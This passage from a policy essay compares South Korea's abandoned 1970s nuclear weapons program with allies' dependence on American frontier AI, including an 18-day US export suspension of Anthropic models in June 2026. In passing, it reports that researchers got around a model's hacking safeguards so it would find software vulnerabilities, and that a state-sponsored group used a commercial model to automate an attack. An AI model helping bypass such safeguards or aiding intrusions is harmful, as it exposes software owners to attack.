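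Coercion explains the cancellation better. Seoul held out while the main threat was to a reactor loan, then gave way within weeks of Habib's visit and the warnings about the alliance. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) draws a similar lesson from West Germany, which pursued nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969. Gerzhoy argues that a security guarantee may not be enough, and that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon its ally. Such a threat is dangerous, since fear of abandonment made Park want a bomb. It can work only if the ally believes that protection will continue once it complies.

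The political scientist Etel Solingen, as Choi and Lee summarize her argument, holds that South Korea, Japan and Taiwan depended on a world market led by the United States, and that the security they might gain from nuclear weapons was not worth the risk of losing access to it. This dependence explains why American threats carried weight, but it cannot explain why Park stopped when he did, because it hardly changed between 1974 and 1976. By 1978 South Korea had committed about $5 billion to American-type power reactors, largely with American export financing.

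Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, also finds that an ally's economic or technological reliance on the United States has done more to halt nuclear programs than military threats have, and that it is easier to keep an ally from starting a program than to stop one already under way. He considers conventional forces stationed nearby crucial to making a nuclear guarantee believable, which is consistent with Park's reaction to troop withdrawals. His doubts about coercion fit the Korean case less well, because the loan was already under threat when Seoul refused in September and October. The warnings about the alliance probably added something that the economic pressure lacked.

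Choi and Jang are among the historians who think Park was bargaining for compensation. In their view, he was willing to stop in return for it and delayed to get more. If so, he did not get much. The Ford administration pressed Congress for more military aid and discussed civil nuclear assistance, but it gave him no binding promise about troops. The bargaining explanation works best for the delay and for Seoul's interest in the details of American offers even while it was refusing to cancel the program.

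In their June 1978 report, CIA analysts wrote that the ADD's "poor performance" and the lack of any immediate need for nuclear weapons had also strongly influenced Park's willingness to suspend the project. Poor performance is a persuasive explanation for stopping the warhead team, which had achieved very little. But Park also stopped the missile engineers, who had made real progress, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

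Most likely, American pressure over the alliance and the reactor program forced Park to give up the plant, and the struggling warhead project was then no longer worth the trouble it caused. The assurances made this easier for him to accept. They had not been enough on their own, but threats alone probably would not have worked on a leader who expected the Americans to leave whatever he did.

### Carter tests the guarantee

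On 26 January 1977, within a week of taking office, President Carter ordered a plan for removing American nuclear weapons from South Korea. In March he announced that American troops and tactical nuclear weapons would leave over about five years. Park had given up his project in return for an American security commitment, and the new president was openly preparing to reduce it.

The South Korean press and officials began discussing nuclear weapons openly that May. CIA analysts read this as an attempt to reassure the public and make Carter reconsider, and found no sign that the government was actually debating whether to build a bomb. In August they warned that Seoul would take a complete nuclear withdrawal as evidence that the United States did not intend to use nuclear weapons in a future war. The following month the ADD received permission to resume work on its long-range missile.

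The CIA's June 1978 report found no evidence that South Korea was designing a nuclear weapon, making parts for one or stockpiling material. The analysts also saw no attempt to acquire enrichment or reprocessing capabilities. The former warhead designers were working on conventional explosives, although the analysts noted that this experience would be useful if the program resumed. They also thought some recently purchased lasers might be the beginning of a small effort to separate uranium isotopes, which is slightly at odds with their finding on enrichment.

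Choi nonetheless writes that Park tried to revive the nuclear project in the late 1970s to counter Carter's plan. The CIA evidence supports a narrower claim, that Park restarted the missile program and tolerated research that kept the nuclear option open, but had not restarted the bomb program as of mid-1978. ADD engineers began test flights in April 1978 partly to win Park's approval for a missile with a range of 300 to 500 km, which they hoped to have by about 1985.

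Carter's plan also met resistance in Washington, and few soldiers were withdrawn. About 1,000 left in 1977 and another 500 in 1978. In 1978 the two countries also set up a Combined Forces Command under an American general, which made it more likely that the United States would be involved from the first day of a war. Hayes and Moon list the command among the reasons Park backed away from nuclear weapons, but it was created two years after the suspension and so can't explain it, though it may have helped prevent a restart.

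When Carter visited Seoul on 30 June 1979, he told Park, "I can't promise that we will freeze forces levels", according to a White House transcript quoted by The Korea Times (2021). Carter asked whether Park also wanted to keep the nuclear umbrella, and Park said yes. Carter suspended further withdrawals that year. South Korea's restraint had lasted through a serious threat of withdrawal, but the test was incomplete, because most of the troops never left and Park could expect American officials who opposed withdrawal to keep working against it.

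### From Chun to the Washington Declaration

Park's own intelligence chief assassinated him in October 1979. Chun Doo-hwan, the general who took power afterwards, did more than Park to dismantle the program, largely because he needed American recognition and political support for a government that had come out of a military coup and had killed many protesters. He closed KAERI in its existing form. The laboratory reopened with "Advanced" in place of "Atomic" in its name and avoided fuel-cycle research for most of the decade. In 1981 the ADD dismissed about a third of its missile staff.

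In 1991 President George H. W. Bush decided to withdraw all American tactical nuclear weapons from South Korea. Park had treated such a withdrawal as a reason to build a bomb, but Seoul responded by renouncing nuclear weapons again. It also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, even for civil use, and signed a joint declaration with North Korea on the same terms. The declaration took effect in February 1992. American troops stayed, and the American nuclear umbrella now relied on weapons based elsewhere. South Korea was also far richer than the North, which had just lost its Soviet patron.

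In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA about experiments that it had failed to declare, in breach of safeguards. KAERI scientists had separated less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s, soon after Chun's purge, and in 2000 they had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77 percent. The government said it had not authorized the work. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern about the failure to report it, but noted that the quantities were small and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. The work showed technical skill, but a bomb would have needed several thousand times as much plutonium.

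North Korea broke its side of the 1992 declaration and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. It later developed missiles that can reach the United States, so an American president who used nuclear weapons to defend Seoul might now be risking an American city. This made it even less clear whether South Korea could rely on the American nuclear umbrella. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol said publicly that South Korea might build its own weapons if the threat grew worse. In *Kim's Nukes, Yoon's Qualms*, Lowther traces Korean interest in a bomb to a lasting fear of American abandonment, the same fear that had moved Park.

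Washington responded to Yoon with the Washington Declaration of April 2023, in which the two governments created a Nuclear Consultative Group to discuss nuclear planning and Seoul reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. Guidelines in 2024 integrated South Korea's conventional forces with American nuclear operations, as ISDP's *Redesigning Extended Deterrence in the Third Nuclear Age* describes. South Korea has much more say than it did under Park, but the American president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Lind and Press (2025) argue that consultation cannot remove the political part of the problem, since American voters may keep electing leaders who are skeptical of defending allies.

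### Submarines, enrichment and public opinion

The United States has also become more willing to let South Korea have sensitive nuclear technology. A revised cooperation agreement in 2015 made it possible for South Korea to enrich uranium to below 20 percent and do some work on used fuel, but only with American consent. In October 2025 President Donald Trump met President Lee Jae-myung in Gyeongju and backed South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines. In a joint fact sheet in November, the United States also supported "the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to the existing agreement and American law.

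That wording commits Washington to a process but sets no date for a plant. The submarines raise a separate difficulty because the civil agreement does not cover military fuel. The NPT allows naval reactors, but a country may take their fuel out of ordinary safeguards while it is in use, so Seoul would need a special arrangement with the IAEA.

Korean polls in 2025 found that about three in four people favored South Korea acquiring nuclear weapons. Support was lower in a 2024 survey of Korean policy experts by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, in which about a third were in favor and just over half were opposed. The experts may be giving more weight to sanctions and the loss of reactor fuel, which the questions in general polls often don't mention.

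Half a century after Park suspended Project 890, South Korea still has no nuclear weapons. It does have a large nuclear industry, capable missiles and American backing for the fuel technology that Washington once made it give up. If Seoul builds plants that use this technology, it will have, with American consent, much of the latent ability to make nuclear weapons that Park wanted.

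## The Korean case applied to allies' AI development

In a Korean-style bargain for AI, an ally would give up building its own frontier AI, or accept limits on it, in exchange for protection, advanced chips and access to the leading state's models. The United States is not asking its allies for this today. Under the closest published proposals, allies would accept limits, a much smaller demand than the one Park faced.

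### The closest proposals

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a package loosely based on the NPT and the IAEA. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and work together to keep dangerous systems away from nonmembers. The benefits could include subsidized use of models, reserved computing capacity or cash. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier chips and software. America's democratic allies would help enforce the rules, because they make much of the equipment needed to produce chips.

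In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) turned the chip element into a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that complied with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Belfield argues that withholding chips would work because they are hard to stockpile. Each generation goes out of date within months or years, so a country that loses its supply soon falls behind.

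Belfield also describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at secured sites, eventually absorbing the remaining projects. An ally that joined would give up a program of its own but own part of a joint one. The closest equivalent the United States offered Park was a share in a regional reprocessing plant.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests "sovereignty guarantees" for the protection half of the bargain. The leading AI state would promise not to develop technology that undermines other countries' nuclear deterrents, which would also reassure countries under a nuclear umbrella. However, such a promise covers only technologies people can foresee. By the time an unforeseen one appeared, the countries that had held back on AI would be far behind economically and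 technologically, and in a poor position to demand a new promise.

No published work seems to have used the Korean case itself to think about AI, so the comparison drawn here is a new one.

### Matching the parts

Seoul could not get plutonium without an imported plant, and an ally today similarly cannot train a frontier model without chips that mostly come from one designer, Nvidia, and one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, compared with one to three companies for many steps in making AI chips. Chips should therefore be easier to deny than nuclear equipment was. But the companies are spread over several allied countries, including South Korea, so Washington would need some allies to help it cut off another, and those allies might reasonably wonder whether they would be cut off next. *Liberal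 norms or coercive counterproliferation* (2025) argues that when a liberal state coerces a liberal partner over nuclear weapons, other liberal states watching may start to hedge as well.

The nearest counterpart to France, the alternative supplier, is probably the open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. RUSI, a British defense think tank, reports in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on the main public repository. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Ford could ask Giscard to hold back a plant, but Washington has much less influence over Chinese developers and cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. An ally without American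 models would lose several months of progress, whereas Park lost his whole planned route to plutonium without the French plant.

Chip exports and hosted access (use of a model that stays on its provider's computers) correspond to the reactor loan, since the ally wants them for ordinary economic reasons and Washington can delay them. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told Reed (2026) that a group of allied democracies could build a frontier model for roughly $500 billion over four years. The project would need about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and, at least at the start, American coding agents. Washington could refuse to supply both, and could also retaliate with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence. Leicht doubts that the project will happen.

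The match between troops and guarantees of access is the weakest. Removing soldiers takes months or years, which gave Carter's opponents time to stop most of his withdrawal, but a provider can switch off a hosted model in an evening. Soldiers stationed near a border would also be caught up in a war, whereas the owner of a hosted model risks very little by promising to keep it running. To make access equally hard to withdraw, Washington would have to put something valuable on the ally's soil, such as chips in a local data center or a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up). O'Keefe saw the danger that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep what it had received. American officials objected to a safeguarded reprocessing plant in Korea for the same reason.

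Checks on computing would serve as the safeguards. Belfield suggests a registry of advanced chips with random audits, and a way to estimate a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message. Chips could also slow down or stop unless they regularly received a signed certificate. Certificates would be stronger than IAEA inspections because they could stop misuse. But they would also let the issuer shut down an ally's data centers, so a more effective safeguard would give the ally more to fear from abandonment.

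The checks are also unlikely to work well at first. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how the IAEA failed to find Iraq's secret nuclear program decades after inspections began, and how states then strengthened the inspections.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

In early June 2026 the American company Anthropic was expanding foreign access to its most capable AI system. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, recounts that on 2 June the company gave NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Claude Mythos 5, which they could use to find flaws in their own software. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards against hacking.

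On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled the models for all customers, Americans included, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export license. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes extending export controls to AI models, and to providing access to them, as unprecedented.

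The government's letter did not explain its concern. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify software vulnerabilities. There was a real security case for acting quickly. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) reports that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours in a government test. In late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. If Amazon could get past the safeguards, a hostile intelligence service might too, and it could have done so during the weeks a full investigation would take.

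Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It added that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to such techniques, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. The government has not published evidence that contradicts this, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey call its rationale overstated. A brief emergency suspension was still defensible, given what officials may have feared that evening. Cutting off NATO and European cyber defenders is harder to justify, because they were using Mythos to repair their own systems and had no part in the reported bypass of Fable.

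Officials gave themselves little chance to consider this. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). In 1975, by contrast, the State Department and the National Security Council staff argued for months about how pressure over the French plant would affect the alliance. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls for a measure between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

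The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on security protocols and to report malicious activity, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a license requirement "should circumstances change", according to Thomas and colleagues. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* announced that Fable would return to users worldwide, but Mythos only to a set of American organizations. The company was still discussing its international partners with the government, so Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey probably overstate the decision's effect when they write that it restored Europe's access to Mythos.

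### How allies reacted

Allied governments asked for access while looking for alternatives. Human Events, a partisan outlet, reported secondhand in *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) that the Trump administration refused to give the G7 allies access to the models during the suspension. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit that month, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the order.

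RUSI argues that the cutoff strengthened the push for national models. A group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK had just announced plans for what they called Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission had announced a technological sovereignty package, with support for European open-source tools and a proposed law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure. Such legislation takes a long time to prepare, so the order cannot have caused it. More likely, the order gave people who already wanted European models a very good example to cite.

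The withdrawal of the 7th Infantry Division in 1971 had a similar effect on Park. In both cases Washington acted alone on something its allies relied on, and some of them were already considering alternatives. The Korean loss was far more serious because the soldiers left for good, while the AI models were unavailable for less than three weeks and Americans lost access too. The June order was also directed at one company's safeguards and did not announce a new policy toward allies.

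The events after the 18 days may matter more than the 18 days themselves. Park's doubts built up over several episodes, and allies have had further reasons for doubt since June. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House wanted an American review of new models before Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests them, could begin its work, "because they're American companies". Britain had been among the few countries with early access to evaluate Mythos, so even a favored ally could not assume its place was secure.

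### South Korea's own models

South Korea is now openly building its own AI capability while staying close to the United States, somewhat as Park tried to do in secret with nuclear weapons. In July 2025 the government launched a project to develop national AI models by 2027, partly to reduce its dependence on foreign ones. *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026) explains that entrants must design and train their models from scratch in Korea. The internet company Naver, an early champion of Korean models, was eliminated because its entry used an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen. Its elimination shows that independence is hard even for a country with a strong technology industry.

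In October 2025, three months after Seoul launched its project, Seoul and Washington signed a Technology Prosperity Deal to cooperate on AI, from chips to models and standards. Washington apparently did not ask Seoul to stop the project. The same month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, pledged 260,000 advanced processors by 2030 to four Korean companies, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. That total is less than a tenth of what Leicht thinks a frontier project would need, and the companies will divide it among themselves. The processors should be enough for useful national models but probably not for competing with the leading American companies.

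Seoul also has more to bargain with than it had in 1975. Samsung and SK Hynix supply the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia's processors need. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* recommends that countries like South Korea bargain with the fact that Washington needs their help to compete with China. This leverage may not last. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) points out that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more Washington will want to make the same product at home.

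Draudt-Véjares and Lee also warn that if the United States pulls back from the region, a Korea that has fully committed to American technology could be left without a reliable partner. Park had a similar worry about the withdrawal of American troops.

### Keeping a fallback

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, suggest that Europe should aim for "AI latency", an idea they take from nuclear latency, with Japan as their clearest example. Europe would keep the ability to produce a "good enough" replacement if it lost access to the best American models, rather than try to match them.

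To do this, a group of willing countries would adapt open-weight models, share data and computing power, and keep people who can build models. Governments would practice switching between providers so that public services could continue if one disappeared. The countries would also agree beforehand on what counts as a crisis. Ward-Jackson and McBride published this proposal in May 2026 and named sudden export restrictions as a possible trigger. The Commerce Department imposed such restrictions a month later.

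The June order suggests that the most important parts of the plan are having a working substitute, even an inferior one, and updating it as frontier models improve. Training a large model takes months, so a country that started on the first day of the suspension would still have been training when the suspension ended. Only a model that was already running would have helped, so latency in AI has to include one.

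Washington refused to let Seoul have nuclear latency in 1975, but it has much less reason to object to a European laboratory that adapts models anyone can download. An ally with such a laboratory to fall back on has less to fear from abandonment and might find it easier to leave frontier development to others. It would still depend on foreign suppliers, because the chips would be largely American designs and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

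Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want to go further and have mid-sized countries build competitive models together, partly because access alone gives them no say in how developers train and control AI. New methods let data centers in different countries work on the same training run. But Europe has only about a tenth of America's operational AI computing power, and the newest of these methods are still unproven at the scale of the largest models.

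### Is the nuclear comparison any use?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes three objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology. First, AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear technology matters to international politics mainly because of weapons. Second, AI has no ingredient that governments can control as tightly as plutonium, because people smuggle chips, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Third, a slightly better AI model is only slightly more valuable, while a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

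The point about plutonium weakens the Korean case less than it weakens proposals for a worldwide AI treaty. The United States stopped Park partly by controlling a scarce material, but also by using South Korea's dependence on American loans, reactors and soldiers. Many allies now depend on the United States for chips, cloud services and defense, and this dependence can restrain them even when the technology is hard to contain.

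AI's broad usefulness is the more serious problem. South Korea still got its reactors after giving up reprocessing, so it lost little electricity. A country that gave up frontier AI could fall behind in many industries at once, and its losses might keep growing. According to an excerpt in BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, while AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops helping. Compensation that satisfied an ally in one year might seem inadequate a few years later.

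It is uncertain how fast the disadvantage would grow. Leicht concedes that a lag of a few months may not matter much in industries where a new product takes two years to produce. An ally with dependable hosted access might therefore lose little by not building its own models, so the main issue is how reliable that access is.

Private ownership complicates the bargain on both sides. Park could end Project 890 with an order because it belonged to the state. An allied government would have to restrain companies and their investors, and Washington would be promising a service that private companies provide. Companies would also find it hard to make the promise themselves, because a government could order them to suspend service. Microsoft has told European customers that it would challenge such an order in court, but Anthropic complied with the June order at once despite disagreeing with it.

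Warning times are shorter in AI, though the difference is smaller than it first appears. Washington had more than a year between learning of the French negotiations and the plant's cancellation, whereas an ally that already owns enough chips could train a model in a few months. But if the French plant had started running, Washington would also have had only months. Both kinds of program give more warning while a country is still acquiring the equipment, and large data centers are hard to hide.

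In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and argues that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is fair, but it makes the method hard to prove wrong, since good and bad matches both count as successes. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered, but Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), thinks restraint was easier for technologies that took a long time to develop and made no money during development. AI companies already make money from each new model. Dumbacher, in *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025), would look to the history of other information technologies instead.

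The largest difference is that Washington asked South Korea to give up its nuclear weapons program in the 1970s, but took away its allies' access in June 2026 without asking them for anything. South Korea was offered help with civil nuclear power, and US troops stayed. The allies in 2026 could not earn their access back through restraint, and building their own models was one of the few responses open to them. Chicago Policy Review proposes a framework in which Washington would set out what determines an ally's level of access, when it could restrict that access and what protection the ally would have against a sudden cutoff. Allies would in turn accept common security standards, report incidents and limit transfers to others, but could go on building their own models.
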